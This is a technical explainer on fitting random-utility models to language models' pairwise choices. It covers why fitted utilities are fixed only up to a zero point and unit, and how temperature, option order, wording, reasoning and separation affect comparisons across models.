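# Scale and normalization when comparing fitted utilities across language models

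## What a random-utility fit estimates and what it leaves undetermined

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome in a set, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Psychologists and economists have long estimated such functions from people's choices, and researchers now do the same with large language models. They ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then fit utilities that would account for its choices. They may then want to compare models, for example to say that one puts more weight on human lives, or on its own survival, than another does.

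A random-utility fit to a language model's choices determines its utilities only up to an arbitrary zero point and an arbitrary unit. Temperature scales also need a zero point and a unit, which can be set using the freezing and boiling points of water, but nobody has found comparable fixed points for the preferences of two language models. The unit also depends on how consistently a model answers. If one model gives the same answer every time and another's answers vary, the first can have utility gaps (differences between the fitted utilities of two outcomes) several times as wide, even if the two have the same preferences.

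### From "A" or "B" to a probability

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a procedure that several later studies follow. They wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a language model two outcomes at a time, labelled Option A and Option B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". This format forces a choice, with no option for indifference.

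A language model samples its words at random and may answer the same question differently each time, so a single answer is weak evidence of its preference. Mazeika and colleagues therefore collected 20 answers for each pair of outcomes, ten with one outcome listed first and ten with the other, at a sampling temperature of 1.0 (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). They pooled the 20 answers and used each outcome's share as its choice probability. If a model picks x nine times out of ten when x comes first and seven times out of ten when x comes second, the probability of x over y is 16/20, or 0.8. Because the two orders are pooled, a model that always answers "A" gets a probability of 0.5 for each outcome.

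Twenty answers give a probability only in steps of five percentage points, and the result varies by chance. When the researchers ran the procedure on a simulated model that answered "A" or "B" at random, its average confidence (the share of answers that went to the favoured option) was 58.7%. Twenty tosses of a fair coin produce a majority of about that size on average, so this figure is the floor of the measure. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, reached 90.3%.

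Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them. They began with a random selection, fitted a first set of utilities, and then kept adding pairs whose utilities looked close and whose outcomes had seldom come up. A smaller study can cover every pair. For *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the researchers wrote 144 scenarios and asked about all 10,296 pairs ten times each. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer as its next word, which gives a choice probability without repeated asking. All of these procedures produce a list of pairs with a probability for each.

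### From probabilities to utilities

To derive a utility function from a list of probabilities, a researcher needs to explain why the same question gets different answers. Random-utility models do this by assuming that each choice goes to the option with the higher utility after random noise is added. Economists have used these models for decades to study choices such as whether to travel by train or car. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the model is called Thurstonian, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

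In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, every outcome o has a mean utility μ(o) and a standard deviation σ(o), and each time the question comes up the outcome's utility is a fresh draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. The draws for x and y are independent. Their difference therefore also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The language model picks x whenever the difference is above zero, and this happens with probability

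P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a utility gap of 1 and a σ of 1 for both outcomes, the fraction is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the formula gives 76%.

Fitting searches for the values of μ and σ whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed ones. The blog post *extracting utility functions from llms*, a programmer's re-implementation of the method, fits answers that the small open model Llama 3.2 gave about 200 lotteries. At the start, every prediction is near 50%, and the loss, which measures the mismatch between predictions and answers, is 0.693, the value for pure guessing. After 800 rounds of small adjustments, the loss is 0.522.

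The other common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of a choice (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other choice) equal the utility gap:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

Under the logistic choice formula, the probability of choosing the better option is 50% when the utility gap is 0, 73.1% when it is 1, and 88.1% when it is 2. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, derive the same formula, with the gap divided by σ, from a random-utility model whose noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ. The probability approaches 100% as σ shrinks towards zero and 50% as σ grows without limit, where the answers carry no information about utilities.

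Normal and logistic noise produce curves of nearly the same shape, apart from the far tails, and a researcher can use either for most purposes, but the utility scales differ. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a utility gap of 1 means that the higher-utility outcome is chosen 73.1% of the time. With normal noise, the percentage depends on whether "noise fixed at 1" refers to each outcome or to the difference between them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a Thurstonian fit with σ = 1 for each outcome, so a gap of 1 means 76%. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025), a statistics paper, sets σ = 1 for the noise in the difference, so the same gap means 84%.

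### Why the zero point and the unit stay free

Take any fitted Thurstonian model, any positive number a and any number b. Replace every μ(o) by aμ(o) + b and every σ(o) by aσ(o). In the numerator of the formula, b appears twice with opposite signs and drops out:

(aμ(x) + b) − (aμ(y) + b) = a(μ(x) − μ(y))

In the denominator, a comes out of the square root:

√(a²σ²(x) + a²σ²(y)) = a√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))

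Multiplying every utility and the noise scale by the same number a leaves the choice probability unchanged for every pair, including pairs that were never compared, because the two factors of a cancel. The same is true of the Bradley–Terry model with noise of scale σ, since the utility gap and σ are both multiplied by a. The number a has to be positive because a negative one would reverse the order of the outcomes.

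More data cannot distinguish between two sets of parameter values that predict the same probability for every possible question, because both fit any set of answers equally well. Statisticians who work with choice data treat this as routine. Croissant (2020), in a guide to the *mlogit* software for random-utility models, states that the absolute level and overall scale of utility are irrelevant, and shows that dividing each person's utilities by that person's noise gives an equivalent model with equal noise for everybody.

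An order alone leaves far more freedom than the choice of a and b. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences without noise define a utility function only up to monotonic transformations, so the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 100 describe the same ranking. Choice probabilities rule out the second set if the model picks the third outcome over the second only 73.1% of the time. A fitted gap measures the distance between two outcomes in units of the noise's width, so without noise, choices would determine only the order.

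### Two conventions and what each does with consistency

The data do not determine a and b, so the researcher has to choose them. The zero point causes little trouble. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a Bradley–Terry analysis of people's votes between chatbots, shifts the ratings so that they average 1000 and notes that this does not change the fitted probabilities or the order. Most studies of language models centre the utilities on zero instead.

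The unit matters more, and two conventions are common. One fixes the noise scale σ at 1. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does so for all of its 500 items, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula does so implicitly, because σ does not appear in it. Under this convention, a model's consistency is reflected entirely in the spread of its utilities, which are far apart if the model almost never changes its answer and bunched around zero if it often does.

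The other convention fixes the spread of the utilities, usually at a standard deviation of 1, and lets the noise σ vary. The code in *extracting utility functions from llms* subtracts the average from all the utilities, then divides both the utilities and the noise by the utilities' standard deviation. This is the transformation from the proof, with *a* equal to one over the standard deviation. A consistent model then has a small σ, and its utilities have the same spread as an inconsistent model's.

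A fit of the second kind estimates the noise only relative to the spread that the researcher imposed. Li and Xu note that, for normalized utility functions in general, the meaning of σ depends on the normalization. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) treats σ as an unknown to estimate, but when it tests its method on simulated choices, it scores the error in the ratio of the utility parameters to σ, which is the quantity that choices determine.

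### A separate σ for each outcome

The noise could have a single variance across all outcomes for a language model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies this case as the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model. Mazeika and colleagues instead fit a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, which makes 1,000 parameters. Two of these are set by convention, and the other 998 have to be estimated from the 8,965 pairs.

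The additional parameters let a fit describe a model that is unsettled about one particular outcome, perhaps because the sentence describing it is vague. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w, y and x have mean utilities 0, 1 and 2, that w and y have a σ of 0.5, and that x has a σ of 3. Under the formula, the model would pick y over w 92% of the time but x over w only 74% of the time, although x has the higher mean. No fit with a common σ can produce this pattern, because a larger gap in mean utility would then always make the choice more lopsided.

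This flexibility has drawbacks. With three outcomes, there are four free parameters but only three probabilities to fit, so the data cannot determine the separate σs. Estimating them meaningfully requires many outcomes and many comparisons for each. The convention of fixing the noise at 1 also becomes ambiguous because there is no longer a single noise level, so a researcher must either hold some average of the σs constant or fix the spread of the utilities. A single σ also no longer summarizes a language model's consistency.

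### Two models with the same preferences

To see how the conventions affect a comparison, suppose language models A and B both have utilities 0, 1 and 2 for three outcomes. Both choose with logistic noise, of scale 1 for A and 0.25 for B. Neighbouring outcomes differ in utility by 1, so A picks the better one with log-odds of 1 and B with log-odds of 1/0.25 = 4.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
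| True utilities | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| True noise scale | 1 | 0.25 |
| Picks the better of two neighbours | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Picks the best over the worst | 88.1% | 99.97% |
| Utilities with noise fixed at 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −4, 0, 4 |
| Utilities with spread fixed at 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Noise scale with spread fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

If the noise is fixed at 1, the fit gives gaps between neighbouring utilities of 1 for A and 4 for B. If the spread of the utilities is fixed at 1 instead, A and B have identical utilities and differ only in their noise. The gaps of 1 and 4 therefore don't show on their own that B's preferences are four times as strong.

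The second convention gives the right result for B only because the example stipulates that A and B have the same utilities. Suppose a third model has utilities 0, 4 and 8 and noise of scale 1. Its choice probabilities match B's on every pair, so fixing the spread would again give −1, 0, 1, even though its utilities really do differ from A's. An experimenter who sees only the models' answers can't tell B from the third model.

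In real data, B would give the same answer all 20 times on about 70% of neighbouring pairs, because it chooses its preferred option with 98.2% probability each time. When all the answers for a pair are the same, the best-fitting utility gap is infinite.

### Which claims depend on the unit

Because a is positive, the choice of a and b doesn't change the order of the outcomes or anything computed from that order alone. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checked whether fitted utility rises with the number of people or animals saved and found an average rank correlation of 0.9998, which would be the same under any normalization.

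Predicted probabilities, log-odds and the share of unseen comparisons that a fit predicts correctly do not depend on the unit of utility. Mazeika and colleagues report that share as 92.0% for GPT-4o, against 50.3% for the simulated random model. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's choices follow an order, but it has no bearing on how wide the gaps between outcomes are. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* defines decisiveness as the average distance of the predicted probabilities from 50–50, scaled so that complete ambivalence scores 0 and a perfectly steady ranking scores 1. On this scale, model A would score 0.56 and model B 0.98. We can therefore call B more decisive without choosing a unit, but we cannot tell from the scores why it is.

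Ratios of utility gaps within one model also stay the same under any normalization convention. In both A and B, the gap from worst to best is twice the gap from worst to middle, although this ratio depends on the assumed shape of the noise.

Correlations between two models' utilities are also safe, because they don't depend on either model's unit or zero point. To test whether larger models converge on similar values, Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It ignores the unit but not the zero point, so both sets of utilities must be centred first. Mazeika and colleagues also warn that utilities from different models are "not perfectly comparable" because each model assumes its own background. A model that already believes cancer has been cured, for example, may place little value on news of a cure. No choice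 of a and b removes this difference, because it is in the preferences themselves. The researchers report little distortion from it in practice.

The size of a gap depends on the unit, and so does any comparison of gaps between models. For example, "B cares four times as much as A" is true if the noise is fixed at 1 but false if the spread is fixed at 1. Averages and errors expressed in utility points also depend on the unit. Mazeika and colleagues measure how far a model's utility for a lottery lies from the expected utility of its prizes, and find that this error shrinks as models become more capable. The trend is meaningful only if the models' utilities have a comparable spread, because halving all of a model's utilities also halves its error without changing any of its choices.

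*UtilityBench* (2026) scores language models by the cost of their mistakes. It fits a Bradley–Terry scale to judgments about test items and exponentiates the gaps to get cost ratios. The resulting costs run from about 0.07 to about 105, a ratio of nearly 1,500. The exponentiated gaps are valid as odds, but treating them as cost ratios makes the costs depend on how consistent the judgments were. If the judgments had been twice as noisy but reflected the same underlying opinions, every fitted gap would halve, and the cost ratio between the worst and mildest mistakes would fall to about 38.

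## Fixing the sources of choice noise before fitting

Choice noise sets the unit of a fitted utility function, so anything that makes a language model's answers more or less varied also shrinks or stretches the fitted utility gaps. The researcher sets some of the noise through the sampling temperature. Some also comes from the order of the options, the wording of the question and any reasoning the model writes before answering. The rest comes from the fit, because no single set of utilities reproduces all of a model's answers exactly.

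### Temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it divides each score z by the temperature τ, raises e to the result, and divides by the sum over all tokens. For the answers "A" and "B", that sum cancels from the ratio:

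P(A) / P(B) = e^(zA/τ) / e^(zB/τ) = e^((zA − zB)/τ)

The log-odds are therefore (zA − zB)/τ. In a Bradley–Terry fit the log-odds are the utility gap, so for a single prompt, halving the temperature doubles the gap. If the score for A is 1 higher than the score for B, the model picks A 73.1% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88.1% at 0.5 and 99.995% at 0.1. In a Thurstonian fit the gap nearly doubles when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, from 0.62 to 1.18 standard deviations of the noise in the difference.

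Many model interfaces have a second setting, top-p, which discards unlikely tokens before sampling. At a top-p of 0.9, a model that gives A a probability of 95% will never answer B, so the log-odds of A over B become infinite. A study of choice probabilities should therefore set top-p to 1, which keeps every token.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that softmax sampling is exactly a random-utility model. Adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature τ, to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total gives the softmax probabilities. Economists studying people have to assume a noise distribution and infer the utilities, but with a language model whose weights are public, they can read the scores directly and know the distribution of the sampling noise.

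Buchanan and Foster assume that a token's score equals κV + ζ, where κ is a scale that turns utility into score units, V is the utility of the option the token stands for, and ζ is a number shared by all tokens in the same prompt. Since ζ cancels, the log-odds of choosing A over B at temperature τ are κ(VA − VB)/τ. We can estimate only the ratio κ/τ from choices, which equals 1/σ, where σ is the noise scale from the previous section. Two models at the same temperature can still have very different noise, because each has its own κ.

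To measure κ, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. They modelled utility as the expected return minus β times a measure of risk, so β is the model's risk aversion. The scale cancels from β because β is a ratio of two fitted coefficients. At a temperature of 1, κ ranged from 0.039 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, almost forty times as high. Two of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models come close to the invented models A and B of the previous section. Their risk aversion is nearly equal, at 0.0033 for the 14B version and 0.0031 for the 8B version, but κ is 0.63 for the 14B and 0.31 for the 8B. With the noise fixed at 1, the 14B version's utility gaps would be about twice as wide.

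Training can also change just the scale. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk aversion but with target scales of 1, 2 and 4, and measured scales of 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99.

Running all models at the same temperature is still worthwhile because it removes a difference the researcher would otherwise introduce, but it does not remove the differences in κ.

### Option order

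Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds for a single prompt, but this rule fails when a study asks each question in both orders and pools the answers, as most do. Suppose a model's log-odds for x are 2 when x comes first and −1 when x comes second. The model favors whichever option comes first, but more strongly when that option is x. The probabilities of x are 88.1% and 26.9%, which average 57.5%, or log-odds of 0.30. At half the temperature, the log-odds in the two orders double to 4 and −2. The probabilities become 98.2% and 11.9%, which average 55.1%, so the pooled log-odds fall to 0.20 instead of doubling to 0.60.

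| Temperature | Log-odds for x, x first | Log-odds for x, x second | Average of the two log-odds | Log-odds of the pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 8 | −4 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

If the model favours whichever option comes first, then as the temperature falls towards zero it picks the first option every time, the pooled probability goes to 50%, and the gap vanishes. If both orders favour the same option, the gap grows instead. For example, log-odds of 3 and 1 give pooled log-odds of 1.67 at a temperature of 1 and 2.74 at 0.5. The gap for this pair is 5.5 times the gap for the first pair at a temperature of 1, and 13.5 times at 0.5. Changing the zero point and unit does not change the ratios of gaps within a model, so normalization cannot remove the dependence on temperature that pooling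 the two orders introduces.

The remedy is to average the log-odds from the two orders instead of the probabilities. If the first position adds a bonus b to the log-odds of the option shown there, x has log-odds of gap + b when it comes first and gap − b when it comes second, so the average is the gap. In the example, the gap is 0.5 and the bonus is 1.5. As the table shows, the average doubles whenever the temperature halves. Buchanan and Foster apply this correction to their open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

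The correction requires the first-position bonus to be the same in both orders of a pair but allows it to differ between pairs. For Qwen 3 8B, Buchanan and Foster estimated an average bonus of 0.30 on one selection of portfolio pairs and about −0.99 on random selections. For models they can only sample, they fit a single position term for all pairs. This assumes a constant bonus, so the fit will be off for a model whose bonus varies like Qwen's.

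Averaging log-odds requires an estimated probability strictly between 0 and 1 in each order. If all ten samples in one order give the same answer, the log-odds are infinite, whereas pooling ten A's from one order with ten B's from the other gives 50%, which has finite log-odds. This is one practical reason to pool counts, and a researcher who has only sampled answers may have to do so. In that case, the researcher should at least use the same temperature and the same number of samples in each order for all models.

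### Whether "always A" means indifference

Mazeika and colleagues defend pooling on different grounds. They argue that a model that picks the same letter in both orders is expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow it to say so, in which case pooling would be right to record 50%. In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It picks the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000, the money in both orders when it is $10,000, and "A" in both orders when it is $3,000. The letter determines the answer only where the two options are close in value. Their Claude 3.5 Sonnet data show the same pattern with "B".

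Buchanan and Foster gave models pairs of identical portfolios, where indifference is the only sensible preference. GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several others chose the same letter nearly every time. In seven open-weight models, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk and 42% of choices between portfolios with equal fitted utility.

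Mazeika and colleagues also found that pooled fits predicted unseen choices much better than unpooled fits for a wide range of models, and they call this strong evidence for the indifference reading. The evidence is weaker than that, because pooling would also improve the fit under the position-bonus reading. The bonus pushes x up in one order and down in the other, so averaging the two orders removes most of it whether or not the model is indifferent.

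The two readings differ on the model with log-odds of 2 and −1, which always picks the first option when sampled at a low temperature. If that means indifference, the gap is 0. If the position adds a bonus, the model prefers x by 0.5 and the bonus hides this preference. In the car example, a bonus would create a range of sums around $3,000 for which the model answers "A" in both orders and the pooled probability is 50%. The fit would treat all of those sums as equal to the car, and hence to each other, although the model might well prefer $3,500 to $3,000 if asked directly.

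Readers of the study argued online about whether order effects undermine it. One critic cited cases in which the order of the options influenced the answer more than their content did, and concluded that the preferences were weak at best. A defender replied that the Thurstonian model already allows for this, since order is one of many contributors to the variance of an outcome's utility. The defender is right about the fit, because with pooled answers an order effect pulls the probability towards 50%, which the fit can only represent as a smaller utility gap or a larger σ.

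Treating a position bonus as Thurstonian noise misdescribes the model's behaviour. Thurstonian noise is drawn independently each time, whereas a position bonus is the same on every sample and reverses predictably when the options swap places. Repeating the question averages out the noise but not the bonus, and lowering the temperature shrinks the noise and makes the bonus more decisive. A researcher who can measure the bonus should remove it before fitting, so that a model with a strong habit of answering "A" doesn't appear to have weaker preferences than a model without one.

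### Wording, and what a correlation misses

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures, and the mean utilities from each pair of fits had a correlation above 0.99. The means were more sensitive to the number of samples per prompt, at least for GPT-4o. The researchers also report high correlations when they translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, changed the punctuation and spelling, relabelled the options (as "Red" and "Blue", for instance) or placed the questions after long software-engineering logs.

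These checks can't show that the scale stayed the same. A correlation coefficient divides each list by its own standard deviation, so it doesn't depend on the scale. The utilities −1, 0, 1 and −4, 0, 4 have a correlation of 1. If halving the temperature had doubled all of GPT-4o's gaps, the correlation would still have been 1. A correlation can also stay high while small gaps change a great deal, because the outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact and the extreme ones affect the correlation most.

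A check on the scale has to compare the sizes of the utility gaps. One way is to fix the noise at 1 in both fits, regress one set of utilities on the other, and report the slope, which would be about 2 if every gap had doubled. If the fits fix the spread of the utilities instead, the slope will be close to 1 even if the gaps have doubled, and the change will appear in the noise estimates.

Buchanan and Foster's theory assumes that κ is constant across prompts, and they checked this in their appendices by re-estimating κ after changing the prompt. One alternative prompt laid the options out as a compact table, and another used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". They also replaced the portfolio pairs, which they had selected for statistical efficiency, with a random sample, and asked four of the models to reason before answering.

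| Model | Baseline κ | Compact wording | Neutral wording | Random pairs | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 1.161 | 1.467 | 2.027 | not tested |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.507 | 0.598 | 0.873 | not tested |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.326 | 0.186 | 0.457 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.330 | 0.335 | 0.260 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.202 | not tested |
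| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.182 |

The assumption fails, because a model's largest κ across the three wordings is 1.2 to 1.9 times its smallest. The changes go in different directions for different models, so using the same wording for every model doesn't solve the problem. Qwen 3 8B has a larger scale than Gemma 2 9B with the baseline wording (0.311 against 0.249) but a smaller one with the neutral wording (0.186 against 0.330), so the choice of wording determines which of the two appears to have wider gaps.

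Wording also changes the estimated preferences. Ministral's risk aversion β was 0.0114 with the baseline wording and 0.0043 with both of the others. Since β doesn't depend on the scale, a change of unit can't explain the difference. It is safer to ask every model the same questions in several wordings and fit each wording separately before combining anything. Pooling the answers first would turn disagreement between wordings into choice noise, as pooling two orders does, and the models most sensitive to wording would get the narrowest utility gaps.

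Adding another option can change the log-odds between two existing ones. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should have left the odds between the original two unchanged, but those odds shifted in every model. On an index where 1 means no shift, GPT-4o scored 0.30 and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, a score that corresponds to a change in log-odds of about 2.7. The order of preference was far more stable, so they conclude that a model's ranking is more reliable than its intensity of preference.

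### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before answering, temperature acts on every token of the reasoning as well as on the final letter. The probability of answering A is then an average over all the reasoning the model might write, weighted by how likely each piece is. The formula (zA − zB)/τ applies only to the final letter, after a particular piece of reasoning has been written.

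When a model reasons before answering, its choice of final letter may contain hardly any noise. Suppose the reasoning favours x 70% of the time and y 30% of the time, and the final letter always follows the reasoning. The probability of x is then 0.7, and the log-odds are 0.85. But a researcher who generated one piece of reasoning and read the next-token probabilities would find near-certainty for either x or y. To estimate the log-odds properly, the researcher has to sample the reasoning afresh many times. Lowering the temperature has no predictable effect on the log-odds, because it changes which reasoning the model is likely to write.

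In Buchanan and Foster's test, reasoning raised κ in all four models, by 4% for Gemma 2 9B and by a factor of 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, which they interpret as more deterministic choice. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Position bias grew in all four and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. Comparing a model that reasons with one that answers immediately therefore mixes the effect of reasoning with any difference in preferences. All models should answer the same way, either immediately or after reasoning. If a model can't do what the others do, its utility gaps are not comparable with theirs.

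### Misfit across pairs

Some noise would remain even if a researcher knew every probability exactly. Suppose a model's log-odds are 2 for x over y, 2 for y over z, and 1 for x over z. These preferences contain no cycle, but utility gaps have to add up, so the gap between x and z should be 4. A least-squares fit to the three log-odds spreads the discrepancy equally and gives gaps of 1, 1 and 2. The fitted gap between x and y is then half the model's log-odds for that pair. Misfit usually narrows the fitted gaps in this way, so a model whose answers don't add up will usually look less decisive than it is on individual pairs.

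For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly instead of sampling, so whatever their utility formula fails to explain is misfit. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation on the pairs they had selected, but only 48% to 71% on random pairs. Misfit also explains why a random-utility model can be fitted to answers collected at temperature zero. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) do this in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, treating the noise as unobserved variation across questions.

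The choice of pairs also affects the scale. With random pairs, κ was higher in all seven open-weight models, by 7% to 47%, while risk aversion changed by at most 12%. This may be because the selected pairs differed more in return and risk, and a model's scores respond less than proportionally to large differences.

Whatever the source of choice noise, models should answer the same pairs. The adaptive procedure in Mazeika and colleagues' study does not guarantee this, because it adds pairs based on each model's own fitted utilities. This is efficient for fitting one model, but comparing utility gaps between two models also requires a common set of pairs. The researcher can fit that set separately to see whether the scales change.

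### What current interfaces allow

A researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can set any temperature and read every token's score. Models available only through a company's interface offer fewer options, and these change over time. The table shows what the two 2026 studies used or reported.

| Model | Temperature | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models run locally | Any value | Scores for every token |
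| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Google) | Run at 1 | Available for the first token |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Run at 0 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Run at 0 and at 1 | Reports conflict |
| GPT-5 family (OpenAI) | 0 not supported | Not reported |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and 4.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Run at 1 | Not available |

The entry for the GPT-5 family comes from Reusens and colleagues, who left those models out for this reason. Buchanan and Foster say that, as of June 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exposed answer probabilities. However, an earlier critic of Mazeika and colleagues had obtained them for GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, so availability may depend on the model or the date. Anyone planning a study should test each interface with a trial request.

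The same critic found that identical requests to GPT-4o-mini sometimes returned a split of about 60–40 and sometimes about 90–10, and that each result persisted for several calls in a row. Mazeika and colleagues had not seen this problem and reported nearly identical results across runs. If it does occur, all the samples for a question may come from one of the two distributions. Taking more samples in quick succession won't reveal the other, but spreading them over several days would. Recording the exact model version also helps, since a name such as "gemini-flash-lite-latest", which Buchanan and Foster list for their Google model, can later refer to a different model.

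If a company fixes the temperature without disclosing it, researchers can't separate κ from τ. They can still estimate the ratio of the two from the model's choices, and so describe how consistent those choices are in the version users receive. But part of any difference between its utility gaps and another model's may come from the company's temperature setting.

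## Fitting models that almost always give the same answer

A language model may give the same answer every time it sees a comparison, whichever option comes first. Its answers then contain no choice noise to measure the utility gap against, and the best-fitting gap is infinite, a condition statisticians call separation. Fitting software usually still reports a finite number, which is determined by the settings of the fit.

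### Why the best-fitting gap is infinite

Suppose a model picks x over y in 20 of 20 trials. Fitting finds the utility gap between x and y with the highest likelihood, which is the probability that a model with that gap would give exactly these answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood is the chance of picking x once, raised to the 20th power.

| Utility gap | Chance of picking x once | Likelihood of 20 out of 20 |
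|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 69.6% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.3% |

If a model gives the same answer all 20 times, the likelihood keeps rising toward 100% as the utility gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. The likelihood is nearly flat above a gap of 6, so 20 answers aren't enough to distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 60. The same problem occurs with normal noise.

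A pair in which x always beats y does no harm if other comparisons connect y back to x. For example, if y sometimes beats w and w sometimes beats x, those answers limit how far x can lie above y. *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (Ford, 1957) gave the exact condition for finite Bradley–Terry estimates. As *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) states it, however the outcomes are split into two groups, some outcome in the second group must beat some outcome in the first at least once. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from each outcome to every outcome it has beaten at least once, we must be able to follow arrows from any outcome to any other.

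Hunter explains why the condition is necessary. If one group won every comparison with the other, we could double the strength of everything in the winning group, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to each of its utilities. The gaps inside each group would stay the same, but the predicted probability of every observed answer between the groups would go up, and so would the likelihood. We could repeat this step forever, so no finite estimate maximizes the likelihood. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the condition is the same for a wide range of conventions for fixing the zero point, so switching between them does not make an infinite estimate finite.

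If a model answers every pair deterministically and transitively, its outcomes can be ranked from best to worst so that each one always beats everything below it. Ford's condition therefore fails wherever the ranking is split in two, and the fitted utility gap between any two neighbouring outcomes is infinite.

Transitivity matters as well as consistency. If a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 20 times out of 20, the arrows form a loop and Ford's condition holds. Each outcome wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same utility, as it would for a model that was indifferent between them.

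A single answer can decide whether the estimates are finite. Suppose a model picks x over y and y over z in 20 of 20 trials each, but picks x over z in only 19 of 20. The one choice of z over x completes a loop of preferences, so the fitted gaps are finite, at 3.0 between neighbours and 6.0 between x and z. If the model had picked x in that trial too, every gap would be infinite.

### Finding the infinite gaps

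Most data lie between these extremes, with some unanimous pairs and some mixed ones. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a procedure for finding which gaps are infinite before fitting. The researcher draws the arrows and then checks whether a path leads from one outcome to the other for each pair. If paths run in both directions, the gap is finite. If a path runs in only one direction, the gap is infinite. If there is no path either way, any gap fits the answers equally well.

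The procedure sorts the outcomes into groups, with finite gaps inside each group and infinite or undetermined gaps between groups. For example, a model might sometimes prefer a kayak to a parrot and sometimes the reverse, but never prefer an asteroid impact to either. The gap between the kayak and the parrot is then finite, and the asteroid impact lies infinitely far below both. When no pair has paths in both directions, Butler and Whelan call the data completely separated. Every observed answer then has a fitted probability of 100%, and only the order of the outcomes matters.

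Butler and Whelan extend the procedure to fits that include a term for presentation order, which affects models that always answer "A". Suppose a model picks whichever of x and y comes first, ten times out of ten in each order. If we pool the two orders, the fitted utility gap between x and y is zero. If we include a position term instead, the best-fitting position bonus is infinite, and any finite gap fits equally well. So we can't tell from these answers whether "always A" means indifference.

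A researcher can't rule out separation just by choosing the questions well. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that we can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results, and that it is stronger than requiring a chain of comparisons between every pair of outcomes. More comparisons and a narrower range of utilities make finite estimates more likely, but no number of repetitions will produce them for a model with no noise.

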